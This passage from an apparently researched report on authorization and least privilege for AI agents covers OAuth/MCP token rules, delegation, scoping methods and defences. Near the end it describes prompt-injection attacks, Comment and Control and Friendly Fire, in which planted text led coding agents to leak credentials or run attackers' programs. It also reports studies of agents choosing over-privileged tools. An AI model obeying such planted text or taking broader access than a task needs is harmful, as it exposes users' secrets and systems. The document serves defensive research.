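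The assistant cannot merge or deploy anything with this token. It also cannot look up the order, because the payment service is a different audience and requires its own token. A copy of the assistant reviewing the change would receive a token that names a different actor and permits comments on the change, so the code-hosting service could distinguish author from reviewer even though both act for the same employee. If the work takes longer than an hour, the assistant has to get a new token, and the company can then check whether the grant is still valid. Choosing the right list of operations is a separate, harder problem.

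Ordinary access tokens have another weakness, which NIST stresses. They are *bearer tokens*, meaning anyone who holds one can use it. People leave tokens in configuration files and logs, where others can copy them. A protocol called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) ties the token to a cryptographic key, and the program must prove with each request that it has the key, so a stolen token is useless on its own. Short expiry is a cruder protection that limits how long a stolen token works.

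### The Model Context Protocol's rules

A company can adopt all of this on its own, but in practice much depends on what the Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. The current version dates from 28 July 2026, and the official MCP blog lists "authorization hardening" among its changes. In MCP's terms, the assistant contains a client, which connects to each tool or service through an MCP server.

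A token must work at only one server. The client has to name that server both when it asks for consent and when it collects the token, and the server has to reject any token issued for another server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that this restriction works only if the authorization server supports it. Clients must name the intended server whether or not it does, so that the restriction takes effect as support spreads.

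Servers must not forward the tokens they receive. If the shop's payment server needs a record from an outside card processor, it must get a separate token from the processor's own authorization server instead of passing on the one it received from the assistant. If the processor accepted a forwarded token, it would treat the request as authorized but could not determine who was using the token or what the employee had agreed to. That would expose every intermediary to the confused-deputy problem.

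If a token is too narrow for an operation, the client can ask for a wider one, which Model Context Protocol calls *step-up authorization*. For example, the assistant may have permission to read orders and then try to attach a note to one. The server should refuse and list all the scopes the operation requires in one response, so that the employee doesn't face one request after another. The assistant then asks the authorization server for a wider token and tries again, but only a few times. A client that acts for a person should attempt step-up authorization, while one that acts on its own behalf may give up.

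This lets a task start with few permissions, but they can build up. When the client asks for a wider token, it requests the new scopes along with all the earlier ones, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. Nothing in the step-up procedure removes a scope the assistant has finished with. A session that begins with one permission can therefore end with twenty, each necessary at some point but not all at once. The starting point may also be too broad. If the server's first refusal doesn't list the scopes a request needs, the client asks for everything on the server's published list. That list is supposed to be the minimum for basic use, so least privilege depends on whether the people who wrote it kept it to that minimum.

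*The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* points out that service-bound tokens have been mandatory since mid-2025. The July revision mainly tightened the rules for how clients and authorization servers interact. As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, a client must now check the issuer whenever an authorization reply contains one. This protects against an attacker who controls one authorization server and tries to obtain a code issued by an honest one. Model Context Protocol (2026) also forbids clients from reusing their credentials at a different authorization server. An older method that let clients register themselves automatically is being phased out. Its replacement identifies each client by a web address, where the authorization server fetches a description of the client.

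These rules apply only where somebody has switched on authorization, which is optional in MCP, as it already was in the June 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Servers that the client reaches over the web "should" follow the rules if they support authorization. Servers that run on the same machine as the client and exchange text with it directly should *not* follow them, and should take their credentials from the environment, meaning settings on that machine. That makes sense, since a local program has no web request in which to send a token. But local coding agents often work this way, and the environment is one of the places where long-lived keys tend to accumulate. A shop could therefore use MCP throughout, comply with every applicable rule, and still have its assistant running on a laptop with a permanent key to the payment service. The download figures don't show how many installations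 use authorization.

### When one agent delegates to another

So far there has been one employee and one agent, but in the bug fix, the assistant may ask a second agent to write tests, and that agent may call a cloud service to run them. Ordinary OAuth fits this chain poorly because the employee has agreed to one client's request for access to one service. The assistant should not give the test agent its own token, because the cloud service would identify the test agent as the assistant, and the employee isn't there to approve a new consent page for each helper. Ibrahim and Li describe a similar case, in which a coding agent passes work to a ticketing agent on a developer's behalf, and conclude that it would take several nested tokens. They also object that a token's contents stay fixed after issue, while an agent may discover halfway through that the task needs something else.

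RFC 8693 allows an actor field to contain an earlier actor field, so a token can list every agent the authority has passed through. But services are meant to base their decisions only on the person and the current actor, and to treat the earlier names as information. Darinor therefore calls this a delegation chain "nobody enforces yet".

South and colleagues have proposed *authenticated delegation*, an extension of OAuth with a separate token that explicitly identifies the agent a person has delegated to. Companies could add it to their existing identity systems. Ibrahim and Li think this is useful but incomplete, because it still treats delegation as issuing and checking credentials. It can show that the employee delegated to the assistant, but it reveals little about what happens when the assistant delegates further.

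#### Tokens that can only shrink

One approach to longer chains is to narrow the token at each step, which is called *attenuation*. If *P*₀ is the set of permissions in the employee's grant and *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on are the sets that successive agents receive, then

P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ …

The assistant might have permission to read and change the checkout code. It gives the test agent permission to read the code and add tests. The test agent gives the cloud service permission to read one version of the code for ten minutes.

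CAPMAS, one of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, uses *macaroons*, a token format that relies on cryptography to ensure that permissions can only shrink as agents pass tokens on. The issuing service signs the original token with a secret key. To add a restriction, a holder uses the current signature as the key to sign that restriction, then passes on the token with only the new signature. The next agent can add restrictions in the same way, but it can't remove existing ones because it can't recover the earlier signature. When the service receives the token, it uses its secret key to recompute the whole series of signatures, and rejects the token if the result doesn't match or the request breaks any of the restrictions.

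This works even if every agent along the chain misbehaves, and no agent has to contact the issuer before delegating. But the service at the end must understand each restriction, and someone must define which permissions count as narrower. "Read" is obviously narrower than "read and write", but whether adding a test is narrower than editing the checkout page depends on how the shop organises its code, since a test that runs automatically is itself a program. Ibrahim and Li acknowledge that the ordering differs between fields and leave it to whoever writes the policy. A token limits one agent at a time, so limiting what several agents do in total requires a shared record.

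#### Ibrahim and Li's graph

Ibrahim and Li prefer to keep the state of the chain outside the tokens, in a graph that the company can change while the agents work. Points in the graph stand for people, agents, sessions and resources, and arrows record who has delegated to whom and who may read what. When an agent asks to open a file, an authorization engine searches the graph. It allows the request only if two conditions hold:

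- a chain of valid delegations leads to the agent from a person who may open the file;
- the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation the file belongs to.

Each delegation can have conditions, such as an expiry time or a network location. A company can also limit how many times authority can be passed on, or require several people to agree before a delegation takes effect. The company keeps its existing permissions and adds the graph to them. Ibrahim and Li prove that adding the graph leaves every human's access unchanged, and that any access an agent gets traces back to a person who has that access, through a valid chain and an active session.

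In their example, a developer, Alice, delegates to a planning agent, which lets one coding agent read design documents and another change the code. A document contains a hidden instruction to push the repository to the live servers. The reading agent may well try to follow it, but the attempt fails because that agent has no permission to touch the repository. This protection depends on every action passing through the engine, and it does not prevent the reading agent from giving bad advice to the agent that can change code.

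The proof is of limited use for accountability because it guarantees only that *some* authorized person has delegated to the agent, not necessarily the person whose task the agent is doing. If two employees in the same department delegate to one shared assistant, the published rules could let the assistant open a folder that only one of them may read while it works on a task for the other. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy, and the company can avoid it by giving each employee's assistant a separate identity.

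The permission checks are fast enough. Ibrahim and Li built artificial datasets modelled on Google Drive and Slack and ran a thousand operations on each, first with human permissions only and then with agents and delegations added. In the largest dataset, with 1,000 users and about 786,000 recorded relationships, the median check took under 7 milliseconds, around 30% longer than without agents. The average check took 2.2 times as long, so a minority of requests were much slower. The tests used a single laptop-class processor and no actual agents, and they did not examine whether a company could keep such a graph accurate.

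### A valid token for the wrong action

All the mechanisms so far assume that the first token expresses what the employee agreed to. Zhou and Zhang give an example in which it doesn't. An employee permits an assistant to send one summary, *S*, to Alice. The company's policy correctly records both the content and the recipient. But when the system turns the policy into a token, the only suitable scope is a general permission to send mail, so both restrictions are lost. The mail service finds the token authentic and unexpired, and would deliver any message to anyone. Bob could receive the summary, or Alice could receive the payroll, even though every component applied its own rules correctly.

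Zhou and Zhang state the condition that this system violates:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

*P* is the approved policy, and *M(P)* is the set of credentials and checks meant to carry it out. *E* gives all the effects those controls would allow, whether or not they have happened. The controls describe effects in technical terms, such as a web request with certain arguments, so α translates them into the policy's terms (who sent what to whom). ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits, and every effect the controls allow must, once translated, be in that set.

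In the example, ⟦*P*⟧ contains only "send *S* to Alice". The effects of the general mail token include "send *S* to Bob", so the condition fails even if the assistant never writes to Bob. This makes it a stricter test than watching an agent's behaviour. Blocking something the policy permits does not violate the condition, though it may stop the employee's summary from being sent.

PocketOS's token, meant only for web domains, failed in the same way. The shop's grant could too, if the checkout code and the payment settings are in one repository and the token grants write access to the whole repository.

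Attenuation doesn't help by itself, because a holder can add "only to Alice" to the mail token, but the mail service has to be able to interpret that restriction. According to Zhou and Zhang, either the service or something in front of it can check the recipient and content. SUDP, one of the systems they describe, takes the second approach. The employee approves a standardised description of one operation, and a custodian program that keeps the mail credentials carries out exactly that operation, so the assistant never holds a token for the mail service. Stevens's arrangement similarly keeps the credential away from the agent by having a backend send the email after approval.

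A computer can verify the condition automatically only if the policy is written in a restricted formal language, each tool's description covers all its possible effects, and the agent cannot bypass the controls. These requirements are hard to meet, and Santra and colleagues' study of mismatched descriptions suggests that tool descriptions are the weak point. A tool can also start sending data to an outside service without any change to its name or inputs, and earlier checks are then no longer valid.

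### Do agents need new standards?

NIST holds that today's identity standards are the foundation to build on. Its engineers describe borrowed logins, permanent keys and excessive access as problems that identity systems have had for decades. They argue that short-lived, narrow tokens that work at one service are available now, and that companies that skip them to move faster will repeat old accidents on a larger scale. They also say that the standards must evolve, and name several additions already under way. For example, *Rich Authorization Requests* let a client describe a permission in more detail than a scope allows, and *Transaction Tokens* are meant to carry a request's context along a chain of services, so that authority shrinks as it is passed along.

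Others emphasise what is missing. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* summarises answers to a separate NIST request about agent security, and finds a consensus that NIST's identity guidelines are the foundation "but incomplete for agents". OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body that filed one of those answers, sees a mismatch between the detailed decisions that people and agents expect from identity systems and what companies have installed. Ibrahim and Li go further and call OAuth ill-suited to chains of delegation. In a comment under NIST's post, someone from Hushmesh, a firm developing an alternative, argues that agents need an entirely new architecture, because an agent's identity is only as trustworthy as the organisation that issued it, including its staff, keys and internal policies. When agents from several organisations work together,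 each organisation has to trust all the others' arrangements.

The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Even Ibrahim and Li's engine uses OAuth tokens as evidence of who has delegated to whom, so it would add to the existing system. For one employee and one assistant inside one company, NIST has the better case, since the shop's code-change token requires nothing new. Chains of agents are different because the existing standard can list the agents but does not make access depend on them.

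The mail example is harder for both sides. A token can carry the restriction "only *S*, only to Alice" in a richer format such as Rich Authorization Requests, but the restriction has no effect until the mail service enforces it. Thousands of services would have to support tokens that limit recipients, files or amounts, and MCP currently leaves the choice of scopes to each server's developers.

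## Working out the least authority a task needs

A token can limit an agent to named operations, but somebody still has to choose them. To fix the bug, the shop's assistant has to read orders and server logs, change code, and deploy to the live servers, but no single step requires permission for all of these. If the company granted every permission the job might need on the first day, the assistant would already be able to deploy while it was reading a stranger's ticket.

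Companies let employees have more access than each task needs because adjusting it for every task would take too much staff time. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) argues that agents remove this obstacle because their tasks arrive as text that a program can read. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* says that companies often review staff permissions once a quarter, while short-lived agents need theirs adjusted in real time. The excess can be large even without agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's finding that cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed.

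The exact permissions are hard to choose in advance because nobody yet knows which files the fix will involve. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing such work in stages. The agent first gets limited access to explore, uses what it learns to choose a plan, and asks separately for anything more. The shop could let the assistant read the ticket, the affected order and the checkout code, and decide about write access once the assistant has found the fault.

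Researchers and vendors have published four main ways to choose the scope.

| Basis for the scope | Result | Who or what computes it | If the task needs more |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's role | One permission set for all its tasks | An administrator, in advance | The administrator changes the role |
| The text of the task | A permission set for that task | A classifier, within the role's limits | The task fails or the user gets a request |
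| A proposed plan | The cheapest permissions that cover the plan | A solver | The solver finds the smallest addition and the user decides |
| Costs during planning | A running price for authority above a small baseline | The service that issues credentials | The agent spends from a budget, then asks the owner |

### Scope fixed by role

Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns that an agent without its own managed identity and narrow role-based permissions may read or change data it was never meant to reach. A fixed role is easy to audit, and text in a ticket cannot expand its permissions. The role can still vary a little, and AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends temporary credentials, with limits that tighten when the agent handles sensitive data or performs risky operations.

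A role has to cover the most demanding task anyone might give the agent. Even if coding and deployment have separate identities, each will have tasks that need only some of its permissions. A role therefore works better as an upper limit on the agent's permissions than as the set granted for a particular task.

### Scope computed from the task text

Noyan tested a system of this kind in September 2026, after proposing it in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. It grants a permission only if three checks agree:

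- a fixed list, which sets the most that each department may have;
- a classifier, which reads the task description and predicts which of 15 permissions the task needs;
- written rules, which remove one permission from certain dangerous pairs, such as reading a database and contacting outside web addresses.

The test used 600 invented requests at an invented company with six departments. Each request was labelled with the fewest permissions it required. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100. To measure exposure, Noyan gave each permission 1 to 3 points according to its risk, so an agent with all 15 permissions had 31 points. The department limits alone removed 27.9% of this exposure, and the limits and the classifier together removed 84.4%. The written rules didn't reduce exposure further, because the classifier never granted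 a forbidden pair.

The 84.4% figure counts every permission the system removed, including those the task required, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The combined system left 23% of tasks without at least one permission they needed. No version met both conditions that Noyan had set for deployment before the experiment: fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a needed permission, and precision had to be at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged over the types of permission.

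At comparable settings, Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model than RoBERTa-large, denied something necessary less often (11% of tasks against 21%) but granted something unnecessary more often (42% against 23%). Noyan prefers RoBERTa-large for security, and doubts that a better classifier would help much because some permissions are too coarse. The permission to read databases, which accounted for a quarter of the excess grants, covers both harmless and sensitive data, so no classifier can grant access to one without the other.

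All the test tasks were legitimate, so the results don't show how the system would perform under attack. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will grant too much if an attacker alters the task description. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) raises the same concern about another system that derives permissions from the user's words. In the bug-fix example, the employee's request to "fix the bug in this ticket" gives the classifier very little information about which permissions are necessary, but letting it read the ticket as well would allow a stranger to influence what it grants.

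The written rules are meant to help when the classifier fails. Without the classifier, they reduced the exposure of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one permission from the forbidden pair. Noyan therefore recommends applying the rules when an agent tries to use both permissions, but has not tested this.

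### Scope derived from a plan

A plan gives the system more to work with than a task description because it lists the calls the agent intends to make. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, describe a program that sits between the agent and the user's services. The agent submits its plan, and a solver looks for the cheapest set of OAuth scopes that allows every call in it. If *x*(*v*) is 1 when the solver selects scope *v* and 0 otherwise, the problem is:

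minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v)

subject to Σ x(v) ≥ 1 for each call, counting only the scopes that allow that call.

The solver weights each scope by the number of operations it allows and chooses the scopes that cover the task with the lowest total weight. Suppose the assistant has to look up an order and a refund. An order scope with 10 operations allows the first call, a refund scope with another 10 allows the second, and a support scope with 12 allows both. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call would allow 20 operations, so the solver chooses the support scope. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of the 37 operations can be reached through more than one branch of the permission hierarchy.

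If the plan needs permissions the agent doesn't have, the solver keeps the existing ones and finds the addition that grants the least extra authority. The user can then allow it once, for the session or always, or refuse. MiniScope keeps the real credentials and checks each call before forwarding it.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on artificial requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack, and found that it added 1% to 6% to the running time. They also asked language models to choose the scopes. For requests that involved several applications, GPT-5's choices allowed on average 12% more operations than the solver's, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's allowed 47% more. *Trust Is Not a Score* cites another study in which leading models left out permissions the task needed and granted ones it didn't, so telling a model to be stricter would not fix its choices.

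The solver also found excess access in commercial products. ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested permissions for 50 operations when its advertised functions needed 32. It could change and delete emails, although the interface only offered to read them.

MiniScope computes the least authority for the plan it receives, even if the plan is bad. If text in an email leads the agent to add a deletion, the solver will include permission to delete, and the user has to notice that the request makes no sense. MiniScope also doesn't limit what happens within a scope, so it leaves the same gap as the general mail token that could have sent the summary to Bob. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore also applies least privilege to the contents of each call and to how much of the result the model sees.

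### Tasks with no single smallest grant

The support scope in the example allows fewer operations than the two narrower scopes, but it might allow issuing refunds, while they might allow only reading. The solver's answer depends on treating all operations as equally risky. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) examined how often such choices arise.

Let *M*(*s*) be the operations that permission *s* allows. A grant *F* can contain several permissions and allows all their operations together:

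A(F) = the union of M(s) for every s in F

The grant is sufficient for a set of operations *T* if *T* ⊆ *A*(*F*). It is minimal if no other sufficient grant allows a proper subset of the same operations. Two grants can both be minimal when each allows an operation the other doesn't.

Xu applied this test to the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. Around 30% of the tasks generated from Microsoft's table had no single smallest grant, compared with 3.2% for Google's. The tasks came from the structure of the tables, so the figures don't show how often working agents face the problem. In one Google example, two minimal grants allow reading information about a project in BigQuery, a data-analysis service. One allows 286 operations across 10 services, including writing to BigQuery. The other is read-only but allows 565 operations across 27 services. A company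 worried about tampering would choose the read-only grant, but one worried about leaks might not.

A single privilege score can hide the choice between permissions that are each sufficient for a task. Microsoft rates its permissions from 1 to 4, and in the two largest groups of tasks, 67% to 74% of the competing pairs had the same rating. For example, two permissions with the top rating are each sufficient for listing and creating certain access grants, but one reaches 355 service endpoints and the other reaches 11. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

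One of Xu's results supports authorizing work in stages. In over 98% of the workflows generated from Google's table, an agent that acquired permissions step by step ended with no more than the minimum for the whole workflow. Not knowing the full plan at the start therefore rarely left the agent with more access than it needed, at least with Google's permissions.

### Choosing a plan that fits the grant

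Even a perfect solver can assign too much authority if the agent proposes an unnecessarily intrusive plan. Zhou and Zhang therefore apply least privilege to the choice of plan as well. For a goal *g*, let Π_q(g) be the set of plans that reach an acceptable quality *q*. Let *A*(π) be the permissions that plan π requires and *G* the permissions in the current grant. The agent should look for

π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

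In other words, among the plans that are good enough, it should prefer one that needs no new permissions.

Their example is an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It can process those records locally, or retrieve a larger dataset and send it to a hosted analysis service. Suppose both plans produce an accurate and complete report. The hosted plan may need all of its permissions, but the report can be produced without some of them. If the agent shows the user only the hosted plan, the user may think the task requires them all. The shop's assistant has a similar choice when it looks for double charges. It can search the logs on the company's own servers or upload them to an outside debugging service.

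If no adequate plan fits the grant, the agent can request a specific addition, offer a more limited result or ask the user to clarify the task. When several plans fit, Zhou and Zhang would also compare their running costs and how much access, disclosure and user effort each requires. This comparison matters most when the current grant is broad, because almost every plan fits. No plan may be best on every measure. For example, a local plan might need access to sensitive files that a hosted plan doesn't need.

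### Charging for authority during planning

An agent can compare plans in this way only if it knows what authority each would use. In *elastic least privilege*, which Parkinson and colleagues proposed in October 2026, the agent sees a price for it. The agent has a small baseline of permissions at no charge, and its owner sets an outer limit on what it may add. The organisation's security staff also forbid certain combinations outright. The service that issues credentials lends everything above the baseline for a limited time and charges by the minute:

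cost per minute = s × Σ h · w

The sum covers all the borrowed permissions. The weight *w* reflects what a permission can change, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The multiplier *s* rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input together with sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something. In this example, *s* is 1.5 when the session has one of the three elements and 3 when it has two. The service always refuses a request that would add the third.

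In the paper's example, a coding agent must fix a public project after reading public issues, which count as untrusted input. Read access to the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Read and write access together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute, because writing to a public project opens a way to send information out. An agent that reads for six minutes, adds write access for another six and then returns both uses 93 units, including a small surcharge for the repeated request. Requesting both at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would use 240 units.

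The agent pays from a budget that refills over time. If the budget cannot cover a request, the owner decides whether to add more. When it runs out, all borrowed permissions end. This gives a limit that holds even if the agent ignores the prices:

∫ e(t) dt ≤ b + r · Δt + owner's additions

Here *e*(*t*) is the total weight of the borrowed permissions at time *t*, *b* is the budget at the start, *r* is the refill rate and Δ*t* is the length of the period. The guarantee holds only if every route to a resource passes through the issuing service, and delays in revoking permissions can weaken it. It limits how long the agent holds authority but not how much damage the agent does, and Parkinson and colleagues point out that a disclosure can happen in seconds.

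The shop's bug fix would involve the forbidden combination, because the ticket is untrusted, the customer's order is sensitive and deployment changes the live site. Giving up access to the order wouldn't help, because the agent may still have its contents in memory and the service counts the order as in use until the session ends. Either the owner would have to approve an exception or a trusted process would have to pass a cleaned-up description of the fault to a separate session. The rule makes the conflict between the agent's roles as user and attack surface visible, but it also makes an ordinary task harder to finish.

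Parkinson and colleagues chose the example's numbers for illustration and ran only a short simulation. They leave open whether agents would respond to the prices at all.

### Whether agents choose the narrower tool

The proposal draws on a finding from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) that, across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases. Each scenario gave the agent a task and six simulated tools, three with narrow permissions and three with broad ones. Two language models and human reviewers checked that every tool could do the job alone. In one scenario, the agent could change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the employee database.

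The researchers made the narrow tools fail at first, with temporary errors such as a lost connection. The agent had five turns, and they counted a choice as over-privileged if it used a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones. Parkinson and colleagues quote the figure without mentioning these failures, which matter because GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in only 5 scenarios, compared with 13 after trying one narrow tool and 35 after trying two. Its total rate of over-privileged choices was below 10%, while Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reached 64.9%.

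The figure therefore mostly measures how agents react when something goes wrong, which is still useful because real services fail too. Yang and colleagues also found that ordinary safety training may not help. After being trained to refuse harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B did far better on a test of harmful behaviour, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training Qwen3-8B specifically to choose narrow tools reduced its rate to 27.0%.

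A follow-up tested the cheaper idea of telling the agent how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models. They added labels such as "administer, cost 9/10" to the tool descriptions, an instruction to follow least privilege, or both. Nothing enforced the labels. The results for the large open model Qwen3.5-397B show the pattern well:

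| Help given | Broad tool before trying all narrow ones | Broad tool at any point | Finished without a broad tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels halved the rate that Yang and colleagues had measured, but mostly because the agent tried the other narrow tools before turning to a broad one. It didn't need the broad tool, because every narrow tool worked on a second attempt. The original measure doesn't count broad tools chosen this late, so it can greatly understate how often agents end up with too much power. It gives 18.0% for Kimi K2.5, another open model, which used a broad tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios.

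Adding irrelevant information in the same format as the labels did not reduce over-privileged choices by any model, so the content of the labels mattered. But combining the labels with the instruction did not always work best. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used broad tools in any condition, but with neither measure it completed only 19.9% of the tasks, usually because it tried each narrow tool once and then stopped to report the errors. The instruction alone raised this to 32.0%, more than the two combined.

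These results only modestly support elastic least privilege. Visible costs influence agents, but much of the effect is on the order in which they try things. The experiment did not give agents a budget they could exhaust, and neither study tested the newest models.

### Who has to do the work

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts least privilege first among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. It divides responsibility for managing those risks among developers, deployers, cloud platforms and the open-source community, and concludes that none of them can secure agents alone.

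For example, the developer of the shop's assistant decides which tools the assistant can have and whether it sees what authority those tools use. The shop, as the deployer, knows which tasks the assistant will do and which data is sensitive. The cloud platform decides how finely the shop can divide permissions and has to enforce them. A mistake by one party can undo the others' work, as happened at PocketOS, whose hosting provider accepted a web-domain token for deletions.

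### When the scope is too tight

Narrow permissions can also make an agent useless. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should judge these systems by false denials, delay and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent. By that standard, the methods above have considerable drawbacks. Noyan's system would have interrupted almost a quarter of legitimate tasks. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use with MiniScope and found that users had to answer a permission request for 18% to 60% of their tasks, depending on how cautious they were.

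Users who are trying to finish something may respond to tight limits by granting far more access than the task needs. Parkinson and colleagues consider this likely, and Zhu and colleagues report that people who configure their own agents often give them full access for convenience. Suppose the shop's assistant stops three times during the bug fix to ask for one more file. The employee may well choose "always allow" for the whole repository. The assistant then keeps that access for every later task, so the tight limits have led to broader access than a moderate grant at the start might have.

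Some of this friction is avoidable. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping related operations into one clearly limited request and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. Under elastic least privilege, the system would also suggest that the owner add permissions the agent repeatedly borrows to the baseline and remove those it no longer uses. The owner still has to decide, because an agent may often need a permission that isn't safe for it to hold all the time.

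## Keeping untrusted content from directing the system's actions

A stranger can exploit even the narrowest grant. For the bug fix, the shop's assistant needs one token to look up orders and another to reply to tickets. Suppose a line in the ticket leads it to post a different customer's address in its reply. The payment service and the ticket system both carry out the assistant's requests, because each request has a genuine, unexpired token, is within that token's scope, and comes from the right agent acting for the right employee. The assistant is both user and attack surface here, because it uses the employee's authority to do something a stranger proposed.

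### Comment and Control and Friendly Fire

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan, with help from two researchers at Johns Hopkins University, disclosed that coding agents from three companies had this weakness when they ran in GitHub's automated workflows. In the attack, which Guan called Comment and Control, outsiders could get the agents to reveal credentials by writing text in places such as issue comments. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes what each product exposed and how its maker responded.

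| Product | What it exposed | The maker's response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Credentials, which appeared in the review's findings or in GitHub's logs | Rated the problem critical and blocked one tool |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | A complete API key | Added warnings to the agent's standing instructions |
| GitHub's Copilot agent | Secrets in the agent's environment | Called it a known limitation of the architecture |

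The attacker didn't have to forge a token, because the agents had working credentials in the same environment where they read strangers' text and ran commands. The workflow started the Anthropic and Google agents automatically, while Copilot started only after somebody assigned it the issue. The vendors' responses left this arrangement in place. According to Guan, Gemini's agent still has the same tools, and Anthropic's still has more tools than a security review needs. But Guan did not attempt a full bypass of Anthropic's fix, so it is unclear how much harder the attack has become.

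In July, the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI policy, reported a similar weakness in agents that check other people's code. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf asked Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to look for security problems in an open-source library. Both ran in a mode where a classifier approves commands that seem safe. Text the researchers planted in the library led the agents to run an attacker's program on the user's machine without a warning. The institute named the attack Friendly Fire.

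The same planted material worked unchanged on four models from the two companies. The Hacker News (2026) reports that newer models sometimes detected something wrong with the program and ran it anyway. It also reports that only people who switch on such a mode and point the agent at code they don't control are at risk, and that there were no reports of real attackers using the method. The researchers informed both companies, but there is no patch, because AI Now considers the design itself at fault.

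### Facts and approvals

The assistant still has to read the ticket, so it needs to distinguish between informing a decision and authorizing one, a distinction that Zhou and Zhang draw for each decision separately. In their example, a grant allows an assistant to send a report to a partner company's contact. A trusted directory identifies that contact as Alice, while a document the assistant has retrieved contains an instruction to copy Bob as well. The assistant can use the directory as evidence for a choice the grant already permits, but copying Bob would require a wider grant, which someone entitled to give it must approve.

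The same source can be reliable for one decision and irrelevant to another. The directory is good evidence of Alice's address, but an entry there isn't permission to send her the payroll. A user can also give a source some authority in advance. Zhou and Zhang mention an assistant that may follow instructions in a manager's task list, within a bounded set of actions. Similarly, the employee could tell the shop's assistant to make whatever changes the ticket calls for, but only in the checkout code.

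A language model cannot apply these distinctions dependably. The defences below move at least part of the decision into ordinary software.

### Rules on each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a permission checker between the agent and its tools. The checker applies a policy, which is a list of rules that each name a tool and set conditions on its arguments. For example, a rule might allow the assistant to reply only to the ticket the employee named. The checker compares each call with the rules without using a language model. It blocks any call that no rule allows and returns an explanation so that the agent can try another way.

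A language model does write the rules. It drafts the first policy from the employee's request, before the agent has read anything else, and may propose changes as results come in. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. Before a new policy *P*′ takes effect, a solver (a program that settles logical questions exactly) tests whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent applies a new policy immediately if it only removes permissions, but requires approval if it would allow any new call. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore only shrink, even if hostile text has misled the model that writes the policies.

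In the bug fix, the employee's short request justifies little more than reading the ticket. The ticket then gives the assistant a good reason to look up an order and edit the checkout code, and possibly a bad reason to send order data elsewhere. The solver would classify all of these actions as expansions, whether the reason for them was good or bad. Progent thus prevents the ticket from granting permissions by itself, but somebody still has to judge whether each expansion is justified.

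Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. Attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defence and in 1.0% with Progent. On ASB, another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents still completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without Progent.

These figures mostly show that a model can write good policies. They provide little evidence about the solver's guarantee, because the researchers had the system accept every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The first policy alone reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%, and none succeeded when a person reviewed that policy and every expansion. Only 6% of the policy updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have few to check in tasks like these.

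Most of the tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Against Claude Sonnet 4, a later model, only 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without any defence, and 0.5% succeeded with Progent.

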